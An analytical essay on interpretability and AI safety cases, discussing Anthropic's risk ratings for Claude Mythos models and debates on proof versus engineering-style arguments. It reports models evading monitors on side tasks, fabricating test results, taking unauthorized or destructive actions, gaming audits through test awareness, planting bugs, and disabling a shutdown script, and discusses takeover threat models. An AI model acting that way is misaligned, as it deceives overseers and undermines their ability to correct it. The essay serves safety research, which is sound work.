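Interpretability could help with Claim 1, because a model's activations might contain signs that don't appear in its outputs. But when Anthropic updated the claim for a newer model in September, it used behavioral tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model completed hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them in up to 22% of attempts on the LinuxArena benchmark. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 15% against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker.

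Interpretability evidence is one part of the alignment assessment, which supports one of the four subclaims under Claim 3 and a matching subclaim under Claim 4. If all the interpretability evidence turned out to be worthless, the case would lose some support, but Anthropic could still make all eight claims.

### Making a model less suspicious

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so Anthropic has tried to remove that recognition by *steering*, which means adding or suppressing a direction in the model's activations that researchers associate with a concept. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Mythos Preview, describes suppressing directions related to awareness of being tested and then rerunning the company's behavioral tests.

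Suppressing the directions made the model modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The researchers would have expected a larger change if the model had been behaving honestly only because it suspected a test.

Steering is an intervention, so this test gives stronger evidence than a description of what the activations seem to represent. It has the same weakness as the ablations of the indirect-object circuit, where removing the main heads changed little because backup heads took over. The model might also store its suspicion of a test in other directions, in which case suppressing a few of them would leave its behavior unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect misalignment that appears only in situations the model believes are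 real. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

Anthropic therefore gave steering less weight than everyday use. Before the release, its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, under monitoring. Anthropic calls this its primary protection against being misled when the model recognizes a test, because the work was real. But ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than the situations in which a model might do the most harm. For those, Anthropic relied on audits, with steering as a partial check. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work on earlier models.

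As with Kaur's red-teaming campaigns, a clean audit is weak evidence unless the procedure has caught models known to have the flaw. Anthropic has tested its audits on such models. In the most recent exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed it, although audits had caught the misaligned models in earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring did flag the bad behavior when it occurred, and the company points out that its staff do not currently use its models in a way that would trigger the behavior. The safety case therefore depends on that pattern of use, which a new tool that kept a memory file could change.

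Activation readings would probably face the same difficulty as the audit, because an investigator cannot read a harmful computation that the test never starts. Anthropic defines pervasive, or "coherent", misalignment as roughly the share of possible inputs that set off misaligned computations, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability. Nobody can measure that share with current tools, so the company has to infer it from behavior.

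Anthropic also used steering to investigate why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online digest of that model's system card, steering toward calm emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did a cautious or perfectionist persona. These experiments support a causal claim about the situations the researchers tried, but they don't measure how often the model acts destructively in use, which a developer would need to know to judge the risk.

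### Descriptions of activations in words

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes in words the activations at a single token. A Claude-based investigator used it while reading transcripts to look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from its output. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

Anthropic lists ten patterns. In some transcripts the model left out a caveat it seemed to consider important. In others it took an unauthorized action because it apparently thought the environment was fake, or acted as though a user had approved something when the user had not. Sometimes it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the descriptions suggested it had already decided.

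Two examples show what such readings can add. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no way to run code, so the transcript alone is enough to prove the report false. The descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests the model knew it was making the result up. A developer would want to fix a knowing fabrication differently from an honest mistake.

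In the other example, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it over many simulated months. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them toward friends, family and a therapist. A behavioral test would count these responses as good conduct. The descriptions suggested that the model saw the conversation as a graded exercise, even though nobody had mentioned grading. They raise doubts about whether the model would act as well with a real user, but they can't show whether it would.

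This evidence is about as rigorous as an illustrative circuit, and in one respect weaker, because it labels activations without tracing how the network computes anything. The investigator read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so the findings don't show how common each pattern is. Most of the findings, and all of the activations, came from an early version of the model. Anthropic reports no intervention to test whether the described states caused the behavior, and no error rate for the descriptions.

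A Claude model may also be biased when it judges another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behavior about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced them. The bias is small, but it is a reason to have people check the results.

Anthropic found that none of the ten patterns was a sign of significant misalignment. It kept the risk rating at low, and its explanation refers to the alignment assessment as a whole without discussing the readings separately. In June, Anthropic had similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, and that the company's interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

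### The rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on November 9. Anthropic again rated the risk of misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings as low. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating.

This time Anthropic quantified its readings. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice, meaning that a judge scored the transcript 6 or higher out of 10. According to cheema, the share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

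Unlike a list of striking examples, the scores let readers compare models. But the link between the belief and the choice is the judge's interpretation. To test it, researchers would have to suppress the belief in the same transcripts and see whether the choice changed, as they tried to do with Mythos Preview. Without that test, the 43% reflects plausible but untested causal explanations. It also comes from audit transcripts, so it doesn't give a rate for everyday use. And cheema finds the figure's meaning unclear because of confusing wording and incomplete disclosure.

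The low rating for Mythos 5.2 is therefore a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, not a calculated probability. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic generally assigns models to risk categories: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

### What policies and reviewers ask for

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. Its Frontier Compliance Framework explains how it meets its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Mythos 5.1 system card shows how the company applies both.

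| Area | Threshold that Mythos 5.1 did not reach |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| AI research | The model can dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI development |
| Cybersecurity | The model can carry out operations entirely on its own, with novel attack methods |

All three thresholds concern what a model can do, so tests, expert judgment and experience with the model can show whether it has crossed them. None requires an explanation of how the model works or sets a standard for a good one. Misalignment is harder to define by capability, because two models might be equally able to sabotage research while only one would ever do it. Evidence from inside the network could matter most here, but Anthropic uses ratings such as "very low" and "low" and did not say what readings from Mythos 5.1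 would have raised the rating.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biology, where Anthropic's results keep rising without crossing the higher threshold. He wants to know what result would have crossed it. The problem is worse for interpretability, which has no agreed scale. Ten worrying patterns in flagged transcripts might reassure researchers who had expected fifty but alarm researchers who had expected none.

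Outside reviewers have also relied on behavior. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release to assess how well it could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR also ran three of its own evaluations and used one source of information that it could not disclose. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR noted that its assessment was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

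METR had earlier reviewed an argument about misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they wrote as practice for future models and published with two reviews, one from inside the company and one from METR. Anthropic (2025) noted that its policy did not yet require such an argument, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold.

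Outsiders have difficulty checking this kind of evidence without the developer's help. Anthropic removes some passages from its public risk reports, but shows the full text to its own staff and to some external reviewers, whom it also asks whether the removals are appropriate. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the headline results depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods or large computing budgets, and that such practices are common among frontier developers. Interpretability findings are especially hard to reproduce because they require the model's activations, and most users can see only its outputs.

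### What has changed a rating or a release

Anthropic's ratings have moved up once since its pilot report.

| Date | Model | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
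| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The February rating comes from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, and the Opus 5.5 rating comes from that model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic raised the rating in August after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain. So far, a few surprising actions by models have affected these ratings more than any analysis of their activations.

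Anthropic did not present any of the interpretability findings described here as a reason to change or delay a release, but it has added a check where such findings could be a reason to do so. *Section 4a*, from the same digest of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before the model became available in Anthropic's internal agentic tools. The team involved included interpretability researchers. The check covers internal use, where Anthropic thinks much of the risk from misalignment lies.

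Evidence from inside the network has had a clearer effect on the terms of a release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and restricts Mythos to vetted users. One of the safeguards that separate them is a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's activations. It screens all of Fable's traffic and passes anything that seems related to cyberattacks to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The safeguards fired so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

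A probe can detect dangerous requests without anyone understanding the network, as long as the activations for those requests differ from the activations for others. Anthropic's evidence that its safeguards work comes from attacks on them by internal and outside testers. It describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible, and accepts that they also block some harmless requests. Although the tool being tested reads the network's internals, this evidence is behavioral, so an attacker may still find a wording that nobody tried.

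## Whether informal arguments can be enough

Researchers disagree about whether the kind of evidence behind the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 could ever justify releasing a much more capable model.

### The case for a worst-case guarantee

People who demand a guarantee usually rely on three premises:

- Some failures would be irreversible.
- A capable model may behave well exactly where people check it, so nobody can treat the unchecked inputs and parts as random.
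- Anyone who accepts an informal argument is assuming that the remainder is harmless.

If all three are true, only a guarantee that covers every input and the whole network would justify a release.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how a failure could become irreversible. A model trained in environments that penalize bad behavior may learn to avoid penalties instead of learning to behave well. Such a model would have a reason to stop people from noticing a problem and retraining it. Christiano thinks a very powerful and widely used model could probably stop them permanently. In other fields, engineers who misjudge a failure rate by a factor of ten can count the accidents and fix the design, but developers of such a model might not get the chance.

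He does not expect today's models to take over, because a few lines of defense remain, but he is unsure how long those defenses will last. Irreversibility also makes a mistake worse, but it does not follow that a proof is the best way to avoid one. A developer who proves the wrong property faces the same risk as before and is probably more confident that the system is safe.

There is already evidence that models can behave well only where people check them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Later that year, Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, found misaligned behavior in 0% of its standard alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action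 to pass them. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction linked to test awareness from the model's activations.

That direction might have made the model misbehave, which Nanda and colleagues consider possible but unlikely. If the 8% is right, the model fooled the tests but not a simple tool that the researchers built from one pair of contrasting prompts, and that nobody had trained the model to evade. A commenter under Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that optimizing against a signal gives a model an incentive to hide from it. The premise is therefore stronger for checks that developers train against than for checks they hold back. It is unclear how well holding a check back would protect against a model that could predict the check.

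In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asks whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%, to be sure they had not missed a deceptive circuit. One commenter suggested running only the 99.9% that people understand, which would remove any deceptive circuit in the rest. Another replied that published explanations account for at most roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that a feature's exact activation value can carry information its label leaves out, and that many heuristics that make sense individually might combine into something unexpected.

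The last 0.1% could also hold a lot, since in a model with a trillion weights it would be a billion weights, as many as in all of a small language model like Llama 3.2 1B. Still, a developer who removes the remainder does not have to assume that it is harmless, and neither does a tester who searches for the most damaging way to replace it. ARC agrees that the remainder needs an explanation but considers proof too strict a standard for that explanation.

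### The case for engineering-grade arguments

Engineers approve bridges without proving they will stand. They calculate loads, test samples of steel, build in a margin and inspect the bridge for as long as it is in use. The calculations don't cover every weld, so the margin has to make up for what nobody analyzed. The margin works because loads and materials vary within limits that engineers have measured.

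Proofs also rest on informal premises. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgment will continue to play a part. Suppose one developer proves that a model never causes harm, but there is a 5% chance that the proof's definition of harm omits something serious. Another developer uses the same definition and estimates a failure rate of one in a million. If the estimate is right, the first developer should have 5% doubt about the model's safety and the second 5.0001%, so the proof adds almost nothing. If there is also a 20% chance that the estimate overlooked a trigger, the second developer's doubt rises to 24%, and the proof makes a large difference.

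It is hard to know whether 5% is realistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Another advantage of proofs, which Gross pointed out to Filan, is that a powerful optimizer cannot game them as it could game a verbal account of a neuron. This will matter more as AI systems write more of the explanations.

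### Three arguments with a shared flaw

Developers rarely rely on a single argument. Suppose audits, activation readings and monitoring each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three are wrong exactly when one shared assumption is false, that chance is 10%, and the second and third arguments add nothing.

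Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the probability of a shared flaw that defeats all three arguments, and q the probability that an argument fails for its own reasons when there is no shared flaw. Each argument still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, so

s + (1 − s)q = 0.1

and the probability that all three are wrong is s + (1 − s)q³.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all three arguments are wrong |
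|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes the combined argument about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if its parts were independent. A fourth argument of the same kind would reduce the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%, because the risk cannot fall below the chance of the shared flaw.

This calculation also assumes that any one of the arguments would be enough by itself. If the three are steps in a single argument, all of them have to be right, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Anthropic's safety case contains both kinds of reasoning. Its audits and its monitoring partly back each other up, but many of its claims depend on its models lacking strong covert capabilities.

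Different lines of evidence could share a flaw. An audit and any activation readings taken during it will both miss a harmful computation that no test triggers. Monitoring is at least partly independent of the audit, since Anthropic's monitoring caught the bug-planting model that its audit had missed. But Anthropic also has Claude models judge one another, so a blind spot they share could affect several lines of evidence at once.

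### The aviation test

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that manages extreme risks without complete proofs. Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in 10⁹ per hour. Since 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years, nobody can show this by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once, and testing ten copies would still take more than 11,000 years.

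They considered two ways around this. The first is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the improvement, much as AI developers fix jailbreaks and retest. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input dropped from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet a target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

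One way to make a program more reliable is to have three teams write it separately, run all three versions, and take the majority answer. If each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the same failure rates allow anything from 0 to about a 1% chance of failure in a given hour. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

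Testing cannot settle whether rare failures are independent. Suppose each of two versions of a program fails once in 10⁵ hours, and both fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Someone who took this as evidence of independence would estimate a joint rate of about one in 10¹⁰ hours, a thousand times too low. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, note that the informal reason for combining several arguments resembles the reason for using several versions of a program. A developer who multiplies three 10% doubts together is therefore assuming independence, an assumption that failed when researchers tested it on software.

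Cheaper computing has helped somewhat since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but then have to ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that judges the answers. AI developers who run millions of graded prompts have the same problem.

Regulators therefore accept evidence about how a company built and checked its software, and require more of it as the consequences of failure get worse. For the most critical code, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An avionics standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini consider certification based on this kind of evidence inadequate. They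 paraphrase the standard of the time, DO-178B, as demanding a very low failure rate, conceding that nobody can prove software meets it, and accepting something weaker. They admit that some people called this a caricature, and others have used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the standard.

Airliners have an excellent safety record, which suggests that informal reasoning backed by disciplined engineering can work. But large language models lack several of the conditions that help aviation.

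Aviation engineers write down what the software should do and then design it so that they can check that it does. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with verification in mind. Nobody designs a trained network this way, and making one easier to analyze has so far been very expensive.

Engineers of physical systems can also build in better redundancy than AI developers can. They can put two flight computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies, and they have good physical reasons to expect hardware faults to be independent. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they also have the same flaws from training.

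Aviation faults also do not adapt to inspection, whereas a model that recognizes tests may behave safely during them and fail at other times. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so investigators can apply lessons from accidents to the rest of the fleet. Anthropic rated four Mythos models between April and November 2026, which leaves little time to accumulate experience with any one of them. An airline can also ground its aircraft after a crash, while the case for worst-case guarantees concerns failures that nobody could stop.

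### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

Amodei's essay argues for interpretability but not for proof. He wants something like an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding deception, power-seeking and other problems. Developers would use it alongside other training and testing methods. In April 2025 he bet strongly that the field would build this within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI might advance too quickly for such scans to arrive in time. He also thought it was too early for laws to require them, since it was unclear what the requirements should be.

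Without error rates for Anthropic's activation readings, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that goal.

Nanda used to agree that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but changed his mind. He calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because its proponents point out that models can fake their behavior, but overlook equally serious problems with reading their internals. Interpretability techniques leave errors, concepts overlap, and it is hard to prove that something is absent. He thinks neither interpretability nor studying behavior will give reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough. That leaves three options: not building it, relying on less capable AI systems to find better methods, or deploying it with unreliable safeguards.

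For less capable systems, he recommends combining several imperfect defenses. He would include interpretability because its errors differ from those of behavioral tests, even if it isn't more accurate. The shared-flaw calculation supports this reasoning. In May 2025 he would probably have started with monitoring models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which weakens that defense.

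In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had given up on complete reverse-engineering because they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They had worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, judging them partly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it was unclear what a somewhat lower error meant. They learned much more from testing on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from an autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, and this was mostly false. They now recommend *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly.

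They also "used to think white-box methods inherently offered more rigor" but no longer do. White-box methods use a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. This tested their guess by intervention, without access to the model's internals.

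Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the transformers with mostly zero weights, replied within days and argued for full understanding. Software engineers can fix a program by changing settings until it works, but then they don't know when it will break again. Gao argues that a developer who understands why an alignment method works is more likely to know whether it will still work on a very different future model. Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress, but concedes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" under the strictest tests anyone can devise.

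A commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it invalidates the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious if researchers settle for a good heuristic argument instead.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the opposite complaint, that judging interpretability by practical tasks favors methods that beat simpler baselines over methods that produce understanding. ARC published the small networks in AlgZoo partly in response to this debate. ARC thinks even the ambitious researchers have spent too much effort partly understanding very complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones.

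The pragmatic side has the better case for release decisions today, since its methods have at least changed what developers know about the models they release. But those methods have succeeded on models that people can still catch misbehaving. The Sonnet 4.5 result gives little reason to expect them to work on a model that is better at hiding, which is the situation Gao wants to prepare for.

### Christiano's estimate

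Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control in general will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could not use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gives no calculation for the number, but he does explain why he thinks many methods could fail together.

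He sorts most current alignment research into three kinds of work:

- Some researchers try to shape how models generalize from training. If capable models learn to game training however developers set it up, all of these methods fail.
- Others build monitoring and control systems. These fail once people, relying on AI advice they can't trust, cannot recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out.
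- Others try to detect misalignment. Detection can succeed and still not help, because developers would have to fix the problem with methods of the other two kinds.

Christiano thinks many of the field's methods are worthwhile, but he doesn't expect their failures to be independent, so the shared-flaw problem applies to the field as a whole.

A commenter objected that existing methods have not aligned existing models, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will scale. Christiano replied that developers are not yet pushing these methods to their limits, and could greatly reduce the risk of a takeover by trying harder. His estimate of the overall chance of a takeover is similar to his estimate of the chance that existing methods will fail to scale. He calls this partly a coincidence, because developers might apply adequate methods badly, or might find a new approach after the old ones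 fail. Better engineering with informal arguments would help in the first case, but the second would require something like the explanations that ARC is trying to find.

### Rigor that rises with the stakes

A middle position is to demand more rigor as the possible harm grows and as the model becomes better at gaming the evidence. Aviation standards already require more rigor where failure would do more harm. A recipe chatbot might need only ordinary tests. A fraud detector at a bank could do more damage but cannot recognize a test, so large, realistic samples might be enough. An AI agent that can edit its developer's code and recognize an audit would need evidence that holds even if the agent is trying to defeat it. That evidence could be a proof about the machine the agent runs on, in the spirit of Guaranteed Safe AI.

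It is hard to tell when informal arguments are no longer enough for a model. A developer can test how well a model hides its actions, as Anthropic does, but a model that is good at hiding might also hide that ability. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the developer needs less rigor, though a high score is good evidence that it needs more. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to try its hardest on the test would make a low score stronger evidence, if the training works.

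It is also hard to say how reliable the evidence has to be. Nanda suggests, without much confidence, that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three arguments that are each 90% reliable reach 99.9% if their errors are independent, but only 98.9% if there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw. To check that a safety case meets the threshold, a reviewer would have to show that the chance of a shared flaw is well under 0.1%, and no current test of a language model comes close to showing that.

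A strict threshold might also require evidence that nobody can produce, which would amount to a ban. Christiano doubts that governments or companies would hold back dangerous AI for long. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even with dramatic evidence of severe risk.

Littlewood and Strigini faced the same choice with software that nobody could show to be safe enough. They suggested that society could refuse to use it, use it with openly limited confidence, or set a looser requirement for its first years of operation. They wanted this to be a political decision about acceptable risk, made without claiming more than the technical evidence could prove. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, and a reactor design proposed about 20 years later needed one in 10⁹. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress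 in anyone's ability to show that a system met the stricter requirement.
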